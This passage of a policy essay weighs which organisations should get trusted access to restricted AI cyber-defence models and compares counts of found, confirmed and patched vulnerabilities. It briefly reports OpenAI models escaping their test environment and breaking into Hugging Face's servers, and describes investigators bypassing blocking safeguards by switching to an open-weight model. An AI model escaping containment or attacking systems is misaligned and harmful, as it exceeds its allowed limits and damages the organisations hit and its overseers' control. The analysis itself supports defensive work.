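Finding flaws may also depend on people outside governments and infrastructure operators. Within a month, an anonymous researcher reported another critical RouterOS vulnerability to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Cybernews' *MikroTik's RouterOS has a near maximum severity bug* gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. The article doesn't indicate whether the researcher used AI, but a rule that admitted only those two groups could have shut that person out.

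### How well the case holds up

Anthropic did not put utilities first when it chose partners for Project Glasswing. No utility was among the launch partners, and many of the organisations that joined in June were vendors. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* names only two of the newcomers, the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik.

The reply is that a vendor can fix a flaw for all its customers, and a water company usually can't. In the Polish case, for example, no telephone company could have rewritten RouterOS. This is a good reply, but it changes the criterion for priority. If vendors come first because so many essential services depend on their code, a volunteer whose code is in the same products has a similar claim.

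Many operators would also struggle to use a restricted model. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that infrastructure organisations have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences. A small utility that found fifty flaws in its vendor's software would have to report each one to the vendor and could not fix any of them itself.

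But operators do control their own older code, their settings, and which machines they expose to the internet. After attacks on American water systems this year, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams reviewed code and configurations, developed patches, and confirmed that the fixes worked without interrupting water service. It doesn't name the utilities or say how many repairs were made, so it is hard to judge how much the model contributed.

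Some of the most useful steps don't require a model. CERT Polska advised that administrators who couldn't patch their routers right away should block outside access to SSH and the other exposed services. To do that, an operator needs a timely warning and somebody on duty who understands it. For many small utilities, warnings and training may be more useful than access to a restricted model.

The reasons for a narrow circle also conflict with one another. Concern about severe harm is a reason to admit many operators, because a town depends on its local hospital and water company however small they are. Trump's order names such operators, and there are thousands of them. A developer that wants a group small enough to watch closely can't admit them all, and an understaffed utility may protect its account less well than a large bank. The practical answer is to admit them in stages, starting with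 those that serve the most people and reaching smaller ones through shared bodies such as MS-ISAC. This keeps the group manageable at first, but the smallest and weakest operators wait longest.

Governments raise a harder problem because some of them also carry out cyberattacks. In the June memorandum, Trump called for faster use of AI across "intelligence and warfighting domains", which goes well beyond protecting networks. An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw has a reason to keep it secret and use it for spying, which leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed. The 30-day head start could make this worse, because the National Security Agency could be among the first to use the covered models. The agency spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and its director decides which models are covered.

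The memorandum would also weaken a developer's control after it approves a user. It requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system their personnel depend on for missions. Trusted access normally relies on the developer's power to cut off a user who breaks the rules. Under such a contract, a developer that found an agency misusing a model might need the government's approval to cut the agency off.

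Legal accountability is only a partial safeguard here. EPIC, a US privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which the public can't read. A European hospital has little recourse if an American agency keeps quiet about a flaw in the hospital's equipment.

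A developer doesn't have to treat a government as a single applicant. It can approve an agency that defends networks and reports the flaws it finds, as CERT Polska and ENISA have done, without approving the same country's intelligence service. Anthropic's October terms moved in this direction by allowing it to refuse customers that are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement organisations. OpenAI has been more open to such customers, and said in September that Daybreak's users included defence and law-enforcement organisations. Separating the roles can still be difficult. At Crossed Swords, a NATO exercise this year, participants used Daybreak to build AI agents for "cyber operations", a term broad enough to include attacks.

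Some would add that powerful states will get these tools anyway. NÚKIB thought it almost certain that Chinese companies were working on comparable models, if they didn't already have them. That may be a reason not to deny friendly governments access, but it has no bearing on whether they are trustworthy.

We also can't use a list of sectors to predict who will need help next. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ondrejka (2026) recounts in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with commercial AI services, but safety controls blocked the work because the evidence was full of attack commands and exploit code. The team turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

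Ondrejka's firm sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in looser access rules. He welcomes the memorandum but argues that Washington has yet to get the best tools to the people defending American networks. Hugging Face is neither a government nor a utility, so a strict infrastructure-first rule would have left it waiting for access during an attack. Supporters of a narrow circle can cite Ondrejka's concession that intruders steal credentials and that verified access gives them another set worth stealing.

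## What is the case for admitting enterprises, SaaS providers and open-source maintainers?

A hospital approved to use a restricted model relies on software from people who may not be approved. A software company may run the hospital's online patient portal, which it will have built partly from code that volunteers maintain. An attacker who finds a flaw in the company's software or the volunteers' code can reach the hospital's records without touching anything the hospital controls. This dependency is the main argument for extending trusted access beyond governments and infrastructure operators, though the argument is much stronger for some applicants than for others.

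### From a hospital to an image library

Suppose a hospital pays a SaaS provider for a portal where patients book appointments and upload photographs of rashes or referral letters. The provider wrote the portal and also sells it to 300 other hospitals. The portal opens the photographs with a free image library, a package of ready-made code that two volunteers maintain.

The hospital's staff have written a small program that copies records from the portal to the computers on the wards. If that program has a flaw, only they or a firm they hire can find it, because nobody else has the code. A restricted model could help them find and fix the flaw, but the repair would protect only that hospital.

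The hospital can do much less about a flaw in the portal, such as one that lets a patient open the file of a patient at another hospital. It doesn't have the portal's source code, and Anthropic and OpenAI forbid users to test other people's systems without permission. The provider can search the code, fix the flaw and update its servers the same afternoon. That protects all 301 hospitals, and none of them has to install anything.

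A flaw in the image library might let an attacker take over the provider's servers by uploading a specially made photograph. The library's code is public, so anyone with a capable model, including the hospital, could find the flaw. The provider can fix its own copy or stop accepting that type of image, but that protects only its own customers. Only the two volunteers can fix the official version, and every other company that uses the library must then install the fix.

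The security firm Hacktron followed a similar chain in July 2026, starting from OpenAI's public help forum. Discourse, a company that hosts forums for customers, ran the forum on its servers, and its software used an open-source image library called libheif. *Hacking OpenAI* (Hacktron, 2026) explains that the firm's researchers combined a flaw in libheif with a mistake in OpenAI's login setup. Within 72 hours of their first discovery, they had taken over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the company's internal code.

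OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse replied to a separate report on a Sunday and had a fix ready by Monday. It also isolated its image processing so that a similar flaw would do less harm. Organisations that host Discourse themselves had to rebuild their own installations. Hacktron has since traced libheif to Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and several web frameworks.

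### SaaS providers

A SaaS provider can fix a flaw once for all its customers, who would otherwise each have to repair their own copy. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, reports an estimate by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat of the work that separate repairs could require. They considered a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool that Java programs use to exchange data, and calculated that 285,000 of three million Java applications in use could contain a vulnerable version. Fixing them separately could take 5.7 million hours of engineering work, or 20 hours per application, and cost $712.5 million.

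The flaw is hypothetical, and IBM and Red Hat sell help with managing open-source software, so the totals deserve some caution. But the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figures. A SaaS provider with 10,000 customers does the work once, while 10,000 companies running their own copies each have to do it, and some never will.

A break-in at one supplier can harm many of its customers. A water company, a county government and a shoe retailer may all keep their staff records with the same payroll service. If an attacker gets into that service, the water company's staff records are exposed even if the company has defended its own network perfectly. So anyone who wants to prioritize protecting infrastructure has a reason to admit some of its suppliers.

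This reason doesn't apply to every company that sells software online. A service that manages restaurant bookings can have more users than one that stores X-rays, but far less depends on it. A developer would need to know what customers use a service for, as well as how many it has.

### Enterprises

The best argument for admitting enterprises is that nobody else can check their code. OpenAI could scan the Linux kernel without asking anyone because the code is public, but it couldn't scan an insurance company's private claims system. The insurer also has to identify the outside components in its systems, including those nested inside other components, before it can use anyone's patch.

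This doesn't show that the insurer needs a restricted model. Anthropic's public models will already look for vulnerabilities in code the user owns. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said ChatGPT Work found 13 security problems in his own website in about 15 minutes and dealt with them in another hour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Brockman was praising his own company's product, and a personal website is a much easier case than an insurer's systems. Even so, most enterprises could sensibly start with the public tools and apply for trusted access when the safeguards stop them.

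Ondrejka, chief technology officer of the military planning-software firm Onebrief, argued in August in the national security publication War on the Rocks that safeguards are especially likely to stop these defenders while they investigate a break-in. His example is the attack on Hugging Face, whose investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial services blocked them, so they switched to an open-weight model and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

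Ondrejka calls the underlying problem "access asymmetry". Attackers use whatever works, including stolen accounts and leaked models, while American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement, compliance and audits. He argues that these defenders respond more slowly when the rules keep the best American tools from them, and that what they learn then benefits someone else's technology. He thinks a model is no use for defence if it refuses to answer the questions an investigator has to ask. In July the White House launched the Gold Eagle Initiative, which pairs government and industry on cyber defence. Ondrejka supports it but says it hasn't fixed the access problem.

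He also accepts the main objection to his view, which is that the same capability lets an investigator reconstruct an exploit and an attacker build one. He wants any access scheme to show that it is worth that risk. He argues for defenders in general, mostly on grounds of American national security, and makes no separate case for SaaS providers.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that an ordinary company can suddenly need capabilities that safeguards block, but weaker evidence for giving such a company the most powerful tools. The investigators had to analyse a past attack, not build a new one, and they did so with a model anyone can download. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now list incident response among the permitted uses of their lower tiers, which are open to organisations of any kind.

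Timing remains a problem, because a company that applies the morning after a break-in may wait for approval while the attacker is still inside. Enterprises therefore have a good claim to lower-tier approval before anything goes wrong, even if they rarely use it. Few enterprises without a red team have a comparable need to develop exploits.

### Open-source maintainers

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, makes the broadest claim for maintainers. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, its chief executive, Zemlin (2026), points out that hospitals, banks, telephone companies and transport providers all build on open source. In the past, he says, only organisations with large budgets and dedicated teams could afford the most advanced security tools, and the maintainers whose code everyone used went without. He concludes that maintainers must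 get the new models free, because any price would keep many of them out.

Zemlin is not neutral, because the foundation was a launch partner in Glasswing and Anthropic gave $2.5 million through it to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Anthropic gave another $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many projects of its own.

But other evidence supports his claim that few people do this work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Paul Eggert, who teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, works unpaid to maintain the main time-zone file for Linux-based systems. The original maintainer of libxml2, which many applications and operating systems use to read and write a common data format, stepped down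 in September 2025 after years of work for little money.

If an open-source project has one maintainer, that person may be the only one who can accept a fix into the official version. The licence lets anyone correct their own copy, and distributors such as Debian patch the versions they ship, but everyone who takes the code directly from the project stays exposed until the maintainer acts.

The PHP flaws fixed in October 2026 showed several governments how much they depended on such a project. PHP is the programming language behind most of the world's websites, and researchers had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to find flaws that would let anyone run commands on a server without a password. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece by a cybersecurity researcher at Vanderbilt University, reports that PHP's maintainers learned of the flaws privately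 in August and spent two months on a fix with OpenAI and outside researchers. It also reports that when the fix came out, the US National Security Agency told organisations that couldn't repair their websites at once to take them offline, and that Germany, France and four other European countries temporarily shut down some government sites.

The researcher concludes that we should treat the code the world runs on as critical infrastructure. If so, the infrastructure-first rule covers PHP's maintainers before most of the agencies that took their sites down. This reasoning is hard to reject for anyone who believes a hospital is important because of what else stops working when it fails.

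Outsiders, however, found the flaws for PHP's maintainers. Eric Wallace, a researcher at OpenAI, told Fernholz that the company now uses a significant share of its computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source code for free. If AI developers keep doing this, maintainers need less help finding flaws, and need it more for the work that follows a report.

That work has grown quickly. OpenSSL, which provides encryption for a large part of the internet, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. A writer from the project says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that only about one report in ten led to an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Showing that a reported flaw can't be exploited is often harder than confirming a real one.

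This is a stronger reason for trusted access than Zemlin's general point about fairness. To check whether a report is real, a maintainer may have to try to build the exploit, and safeguards block such requests. A volunteer can't apply as an individual for either company's exploit-development tier, but the security firm that sends in the report may have it, so the volunteer could have weaker tools for judging the exploit than the firm had for writing it.

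Much of the burden would remain even with a better model. The OpenSSL writer mainly asks for more skilled people, because someone has to understand the code and test the repair. OpenAI and Trail of Bits try to supply some of that labour through a joint project, which OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduced in June. Its security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, told Higgins in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that getting an existing project to accept a fix is the tricky step, because open source has always depended on trust between people.

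### Independent researchers

Max Justicz had no duty to look again at the software in which he found the Ubuntu flaw. Security teams usually start with the systems their employers care about most. Hobbyists choose software they are curious about or already know, so they sometimes examine code that nobody else is checking. Justicz later wrote that anyone who points a powerful model at unaudited code now has a huge advantage.

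He told Fernholz that he had spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits, which is a lot for a hobby, though little for a company. He said he had uploaded only a photo of his driver's licence to join Daybreak Blue.

Justicz also thinks OpenAI has recently "nerfed" Blue, or made it worse at finding vulnerabilities. This is one user's impression, and OpenAI's November terms don't show that it weakened the models. But a Blue user could easily feel held back, since the looser safeguards don't apply to the best models. In early November the company told Fernholz that it wanted to "dramatically expand" Daybreak to include more independent researchers, but under the terms it published later that month, they had no way to apply for Red.

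The case supports both sides. A rule that admitted only governments and infrastructure operators would have excluded Justicz, who reported the flaw to the people who could fix it. But a criminal with a valid driver's licence might have found the same flaw in the same two hours. Justicz also succeeded with the lower tier, which makes it harder to argue that people like him need the higher one. We also can't infer from one success how many other users of Blue found nothing, or kept quiet about what they found.

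Hacktron's work on the OpenAI forum raises a different doubt, about permission. OpenAI paid the firm $6,500 for reporting the mistake in its logins, but said that its bounty programme had explicitly excluded testing of the Discourse-hosted forum and that the reward didn't cover the firm's actions there. Hacktron says it took care not to learn anything sensitive. Even well-meaning researchers may go further than a system's owner has agreed to, and a developer can't tell from an identity check which of them will. Developers therefore have reason to look at how applicants have handled earlier findings. The same risk makes research on a copy of the software, running on the researcher's own machine, easier to approve than research on a live service.

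### OpenAI's argument for wide access

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that developers should equip trusted defenders "at every level" before attackers catch up, rather than limit cyber-capable models to "a very small number of approved partners". It appeared on 30 April, three weeks after Anthropic launched Glasswing with a few dozen organisations. OpenAI thinks the capability will almost certainly spread around the world, and that criminals can already do real harm with weaker models. It also believes society gains most when security improves everywhere.

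It calls this approach "controlled acceleration". A user who wants to secure personal code would get modest access, and an organisation that can protect many others would get more. The more capable or permissive the model, the stronger the vetting and monitoring. If the risk rises, OpenAI can lower a user's quota, require a new identity check, move the user to a lower tier or end access.

The plan's priorities are less democratic than this sounds. Among companies, OpenAI prioritises those whose work can protect "thousands or millions of downstream users", such as the largest cloud companies, major security platforms and infrastructure operators. It starts with finance. Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities couldn't run the models themselves, so OpenAI intends to reach them through intermediaries such as managed security providers, which defend other organisations' systems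 for a fee. Open-source maintainers appear mainly in a passage on OpenAI's efforts to secure the software it depends on. The company gave them a clearer place in September, when it listed them among the priorities for its $1 billion of credits.

On 21 October OpenAI added proposals for governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI still wants defenders to have advanced models, but it also asks governments to require model developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them and the people who use them to secure the systems they control. It also wants action on decades-old problems, including insecure software and underfunded maintenance. This position is more complete than the April plan, because a badly defended company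 with a powerful model may endanger others.

The claim that the head start will be short can support different views on who should get access. NÚKIB's forecast of rapid spread can be a reason to favour hospitals and utilities, which take longest to make repairs, but OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion from much the same prediction. The disagreement is about whether approvals are scarce. If a developer can check and monitor only a few hundred organisations, each SaaS provider it admits may delay a hospital, but a developer that can handle many thousands doesn't have to choose between them.

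OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer the second answer, because it sells the models. When Daybreak was new, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities* reported that OpenAI was asking interested organisations to request a vulnerability scan or contact its sales teams. Since June, security vendors in its partner programme have been able to build its models into the products they sell, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. Anthropic charges for its restricted models too, so it also earns more when it widens access.

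This interest affects the groups unequally. Banks and SaaS providers can become large customers, while giving volunteers free access costs the developer money. A developer guided by revenue will therefore tend to find the case for enterprises convincing and to put off the maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for offering free credits for open-source work, although neither has promised to provide them permanently.

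The August open letter for wider access shows a similar tilt. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* lists signatories including SaaS providers such as Shopify, ServiceNow and Snowflake, as well as banks, Anthropic and dozens of security companies, but no hospital, water company or power company. Many of the signatories would gain from selling or using these tools, so the letter shows what the industry wants but is poor evidence of what small operators need.

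### Firms with wide reach attract attackers

Attackers also know that breaking into one payroll service can give them a way into thousands of employers. A provider's reach strengthens its case for access, but it also attracts more break-in attempts, and some of those could let attackers steal its approved account.

Open-source projects face the same problem with far less money for defence. In December 2024, according to Kumari, attackers broke into the system that builds Ultralytics, an open-source computer vision project, and put malicious code into packages that users download. Earlier that year, a contributor to the xz compression library was found to have planted a back door in it after spending about two years earning its maintainer's trust. Maintainer status is therefore useful evidence that someone can influence the code, but weaker evidence that they are acting in good faith.

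Attackers targeted these projects even when there was no restricted model to steal. An intruder who controls a SaaS provider's servers can usually read its customers' data. If the provider has trusted access, the intruder could also gain a tool for attacking other targets, and perhaps a list of flaws that the provider has found in its own product but not yet repaired. That list would be especially dangerous to the provider's customers, but if the provider never looks for the flaws, they remain for somebody else to find. On balance, reach is a good reason to admit a provider, as long as it can protect the account and quickly repairs the flaws it finds.

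OpenAI's plan to serve small hospitals through managed security providers concentrates this risk further. TechInformed noted that the plan shifts more responsibility for oversight to these providers. An intruder who takes over one of them may gain an approved account and a way into many clients' networks.

Developers could therefore ask more of applicants that many others depend on. Anthropic's published security controls vary by access tier rather than by how many others depend on the applicant. For Defense Access, the portal provider with 301 hospital customers must meet the same requirements as a company that runs a single shop.

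## Does wider access lead to more repaired software?

The case for admitting SaaS providers, enterprises and maintainers depends on the assumption that if more people use restricted models, more software will be repaired. One way to test this is to count how many flaws reach each stage of repair: discovery, confirmation, disclosure, patching and installation of the patch. AI developers and their partners have published many counts since April, but mostly for the early stages.

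### Anthropic's scan of open-source code

The most detailed record is Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws it found by running its own Claude models on open-source software. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates (crashes or suspected vulnerabilities). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects. The maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, had released fixes for 629 flaws.

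That is about 12% of what Anthropic reported. The share of real flaws patched may be higher, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review and some may be false alarms. The 94.2% figure doesn't measure how many repairs are waiting, because the firms count a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

The patched share was lower earlier in the year. On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By 2 October there were 516 patches for 6,157 flaws, or 8% (Software Improvement Group, *Mythos and project Glasswing explained (October 2026 update)*, 2026). The share rose to 12% a month later, partly because the total shrank. Anthropic had stopped counting many reported flaws that duplicated its other findings, along with some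 it had withdrawn (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Maintainers also released 113 more patches that month.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of its reports were still within the 90 days it allows before publishing details, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about three-fifths of the flaws reported by then would still have no known patch more than five months later, leaving aside any that Anthropic has since removed from the count.

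Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. An average taken so soon after the launch can only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out those that take longer to patch.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Anthropic hides some details of each entry until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates. This comparison makes the result look worse than it is, because Anthropic hasn't sent most of the candidates to anyone, and maintainers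 can't patch flaws that nobody has reported.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic reported many flaws and few patches while asking the public to trust it about the details. Anthropic now publishes details of some findings, but outsiders still can't check the flaws it keeps hidden.

More fundamentally, we can learn little from the dashboard's counts about what happens when more people get the model themselves, because Anthropic did the searching and sent the results to maintainers, many of whom may not have had the model. Infosecurity Magazine presents these figures as the results of Project Glasswing, but they leave out what the partners found in their own code.

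### Organisations that own the code

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic figures that CNA reported on 6 October. Anthropic had found another 5,500 by October by scanning open-source code itself. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated critical or high severity.

The 129,000 figure comes from reports by 33 partners, as Software Improvement Group notes, an average of about 3,900 each. Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher because most partners aren't in the count. That may be right, but the partners that replied could be those with the most to report.

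Neither CNA nor Software Improvement Group reports how many of these flaws the partners repaired. Software Improvement Group, which sells code assessments, concludes that defenders have fixed only a small share of what they found. Its evidence is the 516 patches from Anthropic's open-source scan, but that count does not measure repairs inside a bank or a cloud company.

Mozilla provides the clearest example of access leading to repairs. Its staff found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier two-week search with Claude Opus 4.6 that found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. The two searches may have differed in effort and cost, so we can't credit the whole increase to the newer model. Mozilla could repair the flaws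 because it employs people who know the code and decide when to release a new version. Firefox is open source, so open code does not by itself make repairs slow.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic does not say how many bugs Cloudflare repaired, but it says a recent release from Palo Alto Networks, another partner, contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

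The largest published count of completed repairs comes from the use of a public model rather than a restricted one. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks this spring. Anthropic says they were faster than open-source projects largely because enterprises were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. It doesn't say how serious the flaws were. The public model may well have missed the hardest ones, but its users still made many repairs without special approval.

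### Findings that come with an engineer

In Patch the Planet, the joint project of OpenAI and Trail of Bits, engineers reproduce each suspected flaw, remove duplicates and test a proposed fix before a maintainer sees it. The maintainer still decides whether to accept the fix and when to disclose the flaw.

On 25 October the project listed 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). These findings are not necessarily confirmed or serious flaws. The project had written patches for 679 of them, about a third, and maintainers had accepted 466 of those patches, about two-thirds.

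A patch can also cause a regression, meaning it damages something that worked before. On 21 October, Trail of Bits published a study of more than 130 changes that projects had merged, and reported 21 regressions. Sixteen affected what the software does, four affected building or testing it, and one made it slower. The firm said none broke a security protection.

That is roughly one regression for every six merged changes, even though engineers and maintainers had looked at the patches first. Trail of Bits was assessing its own work and, as Exame points out, the study doesn't show that AI writes better patches than programmers do. We also can't tell from the figures how many regressions there would have been if people had written the patches by hand. Still, the figures help explain why a careful maintainer won't simply accept whatever a model proposes, since a volunteer who merges a bad patch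 will probably have to repair it.

### How reliable the reports are

ENISA and CERT-EU had better results in a joint study of 27 software projects, published in November. They used several advanced models, including OpenAI's, which they accessed through Daybreak. Software maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as genuine, according to OpenAI's summary.

The maintainers' judgement is valuable because they know how people use the code. But the 95% covers only issues that maintainers assessed, and OpenAI doesn't say how many issues the agencies found, discarded or left waiting. Staff may have removed weak findings first, and maintainers may have started with the most convincing ones. The figure also combines results from several models, so we can't credit OpenAI's models with all of it. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the confirmed issues now have patches.

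Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. He said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck cites the curl result to argue that Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves, shifts work onto people who are already short of time.

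Anthropic's own checks produced a much better result, with only one false alarm among 97 findings rated critical or serious from 48 projects, according to The Geek's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода*. The two results could both be accurate, because Anthropic checked only the highest-rated findings across many projects, while Stenberg went through what he received for one. For a maintainer, the number of false alarms matters as much as the percentage, because each one takes time to rule out.

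### Why nobody can add these totals up

The table sets the counts side by side. A dash marks a stage for which the sources above report no number.

| | Found | Confirmed | Disclosed to maintainers | Patched | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's open-source scan**, to 2 November | 37,966 | 6,009 | 5,087 | 629 | – |
| **Glasswing partners**, April to July | – | At least 129,000 | – | – | – |
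| **Cloudflare**, by 22 May | 2,000 | – | Own code | – | – |
| **Mozilla**, Firefox 150 | – | 271 | Own code | 271 | – |
| **Claude Security customers**, three weeks in spring | – | – | Own code | Over 2,100 | – |
| **Patch the Planet**, to 25 October | 1,995 | – | – | 679 written, 466 accepted | – |
| **ENISA and CERT-EU**, 27 projects | – | 95% of 88 | At least 88 | – | – |

Adding the rows could count some flaws twice, since Cloudflare is a Glasswing partner and its 2,000 bugs may be part of the 129,000. The figures also measure different things. Anthropic's 37,966 candidates include anything a model flagged as a possible flaw, while Mozilla's 271 are flaws its engineers thought worth fixing. Outside firms confirmed Anthropic's findings and maintainers confirmed those in the European study, but CNA doesn't report who verified the partners' findings.

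A model's own severity ratings aren't a safe substitute for human ones. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Over 90% were real flaws, but the reviewers agreed with the model's rating for only 62% of the 1,752.

Percentages mislead as easily as totals, because they depend on what is counted as a finding. Maintainers have accepted patches for 23% of Patch the Planet's findings. They have patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported, but under 2% of its 37,966 candidates. Patch the Planet's findings fall somewhere between raw candidates and checked reports, so neither Anthropic figure is a fair comparison, and the percentages don't show that adding engineers doubles the rate of repair.

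The last column is empty. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, and its dashboard doesn't track installation. Organisations that must choose which patches to install first are also getting less public help. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that the US standards agency NIST has moved about 29,000 backlogged vulnerabilities in its national database to "Not Scheduled".

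### Too few users, or too few people to make repairs?

The backlog may be due to limits on people's time rather than on access. Anthropic says a shortage of people to check findings has held back its own work. Some maintainers asked it to slow down, and in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* it promises to try to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports. If people's time is what limits repairs, approving another thousand researchers to search popular open-source code would mostly add to the backlog.

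Duplicates would make this worse. Garrity counts 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, even though all the entries come from one company's searches and it can compare its own results. A thousand separate users couldn't easily compare theirs, so maintainers would have to sort out the repeats.

But the backlog may also exist because the people able to write patches lack access and money. Resilient Cyber argues that maintainers want fewer reports rather than better ones. Anthropic, however, says they asked for more time to design patches, and a capable model or a paid colleague could save them time. According to Anthropic, many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Anthropic includes a possible patch with its report to maintainers when it has one, but they still have to adapt and test it.

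The evidence for a shortage of paid labour is stronger than the evidence for a shortage of access. Mozilla had both a restricted model and paid engineers. Claude Security's customers had a public model and, presumably, paid staff. Patch the Planet brought engineers to projects that needed them. None of these cases shows what a volunteer can do with a restricted model and no extra help, which is what matters most for deciding whether to admit maintainers. Some maintainers may already have a restricted model through Claude for Open Source, but Anthropic's dashboard doesn't separate their projects from the others.

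Access and money also tend to come together. AI developers have offered maintainers free credits, and in August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. If repairs speed up next year, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the money.

From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a newly reported serious flaw before it publishes the details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). It reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Reports that no human has reviewed are exempt. Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines could put more pressure on maintainers, and it is already giving them an extra 30 days for serious flaws that have passed the 90-day limit.

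For now, this evidence favours admitting applicants who can repair what they find, such as an insurer whose staff maintain its private code. Another outsider searching the Linux kernel is more likely to repeat someone else's work. A maintainer with no spare time may benefit more from an engineer's help than from access to a model.

### What evidence would settle it

A small trial could separate the effects of access and money. An AI developer could randomly assign open-source projects with a backlog of confirmed flaws to four groups. One group would get a restricted model, another paid engineering time, a third both, and the last neither. After 90 days, researchers would compare the share of serious flaws with a released patch, the number of regressions and the hours each maintainer spent.

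If projects given only the model repaired many more flaws than projects given nothing new, lack of access was limiting repairs. If only the projects given paid engineers improved, volunteers mainly need money. If only the projects given both improved, a developer that offered access alone would achieve little. Comparing maintainers who apply for access with those who don't would be cheaper but misleading, because people who find time to apply probably also have more time to write patches.

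Anthropic already surveys its partners, so it could answer part of the question sooner. It could ask how many of the 129,000 flaws they have repaired, how long the repairs took and who wrote the patches, then publish separate results for software vendors, online services and infrastructure operators. A low repair rate among infrastructure operators and a high one among vendors would suggest that the operators are finding flaws in products they can't change.

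Counting installed patches would require software makers to report how many active copies run the corrected version. A browser maker can often estimate this from automatic updates, and a SaaS provider can check its own servers.

There is little evidence on whether wider access reduces successful attacks, which is the outcome that ultimately matters. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of published vulnerabilities was far higher in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers exploited wasn't growing from year to year. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two. Defenders may have repaired the dangerous flaws in time, or attackers may have had little use for most of the vulnerabilities. Researchers could test this by comparing how often attackers exploit flaws whose details become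 public before a patch exists with how often they exploit similar flaws that maintainers patched first.

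## Can defenders have the results without the model?

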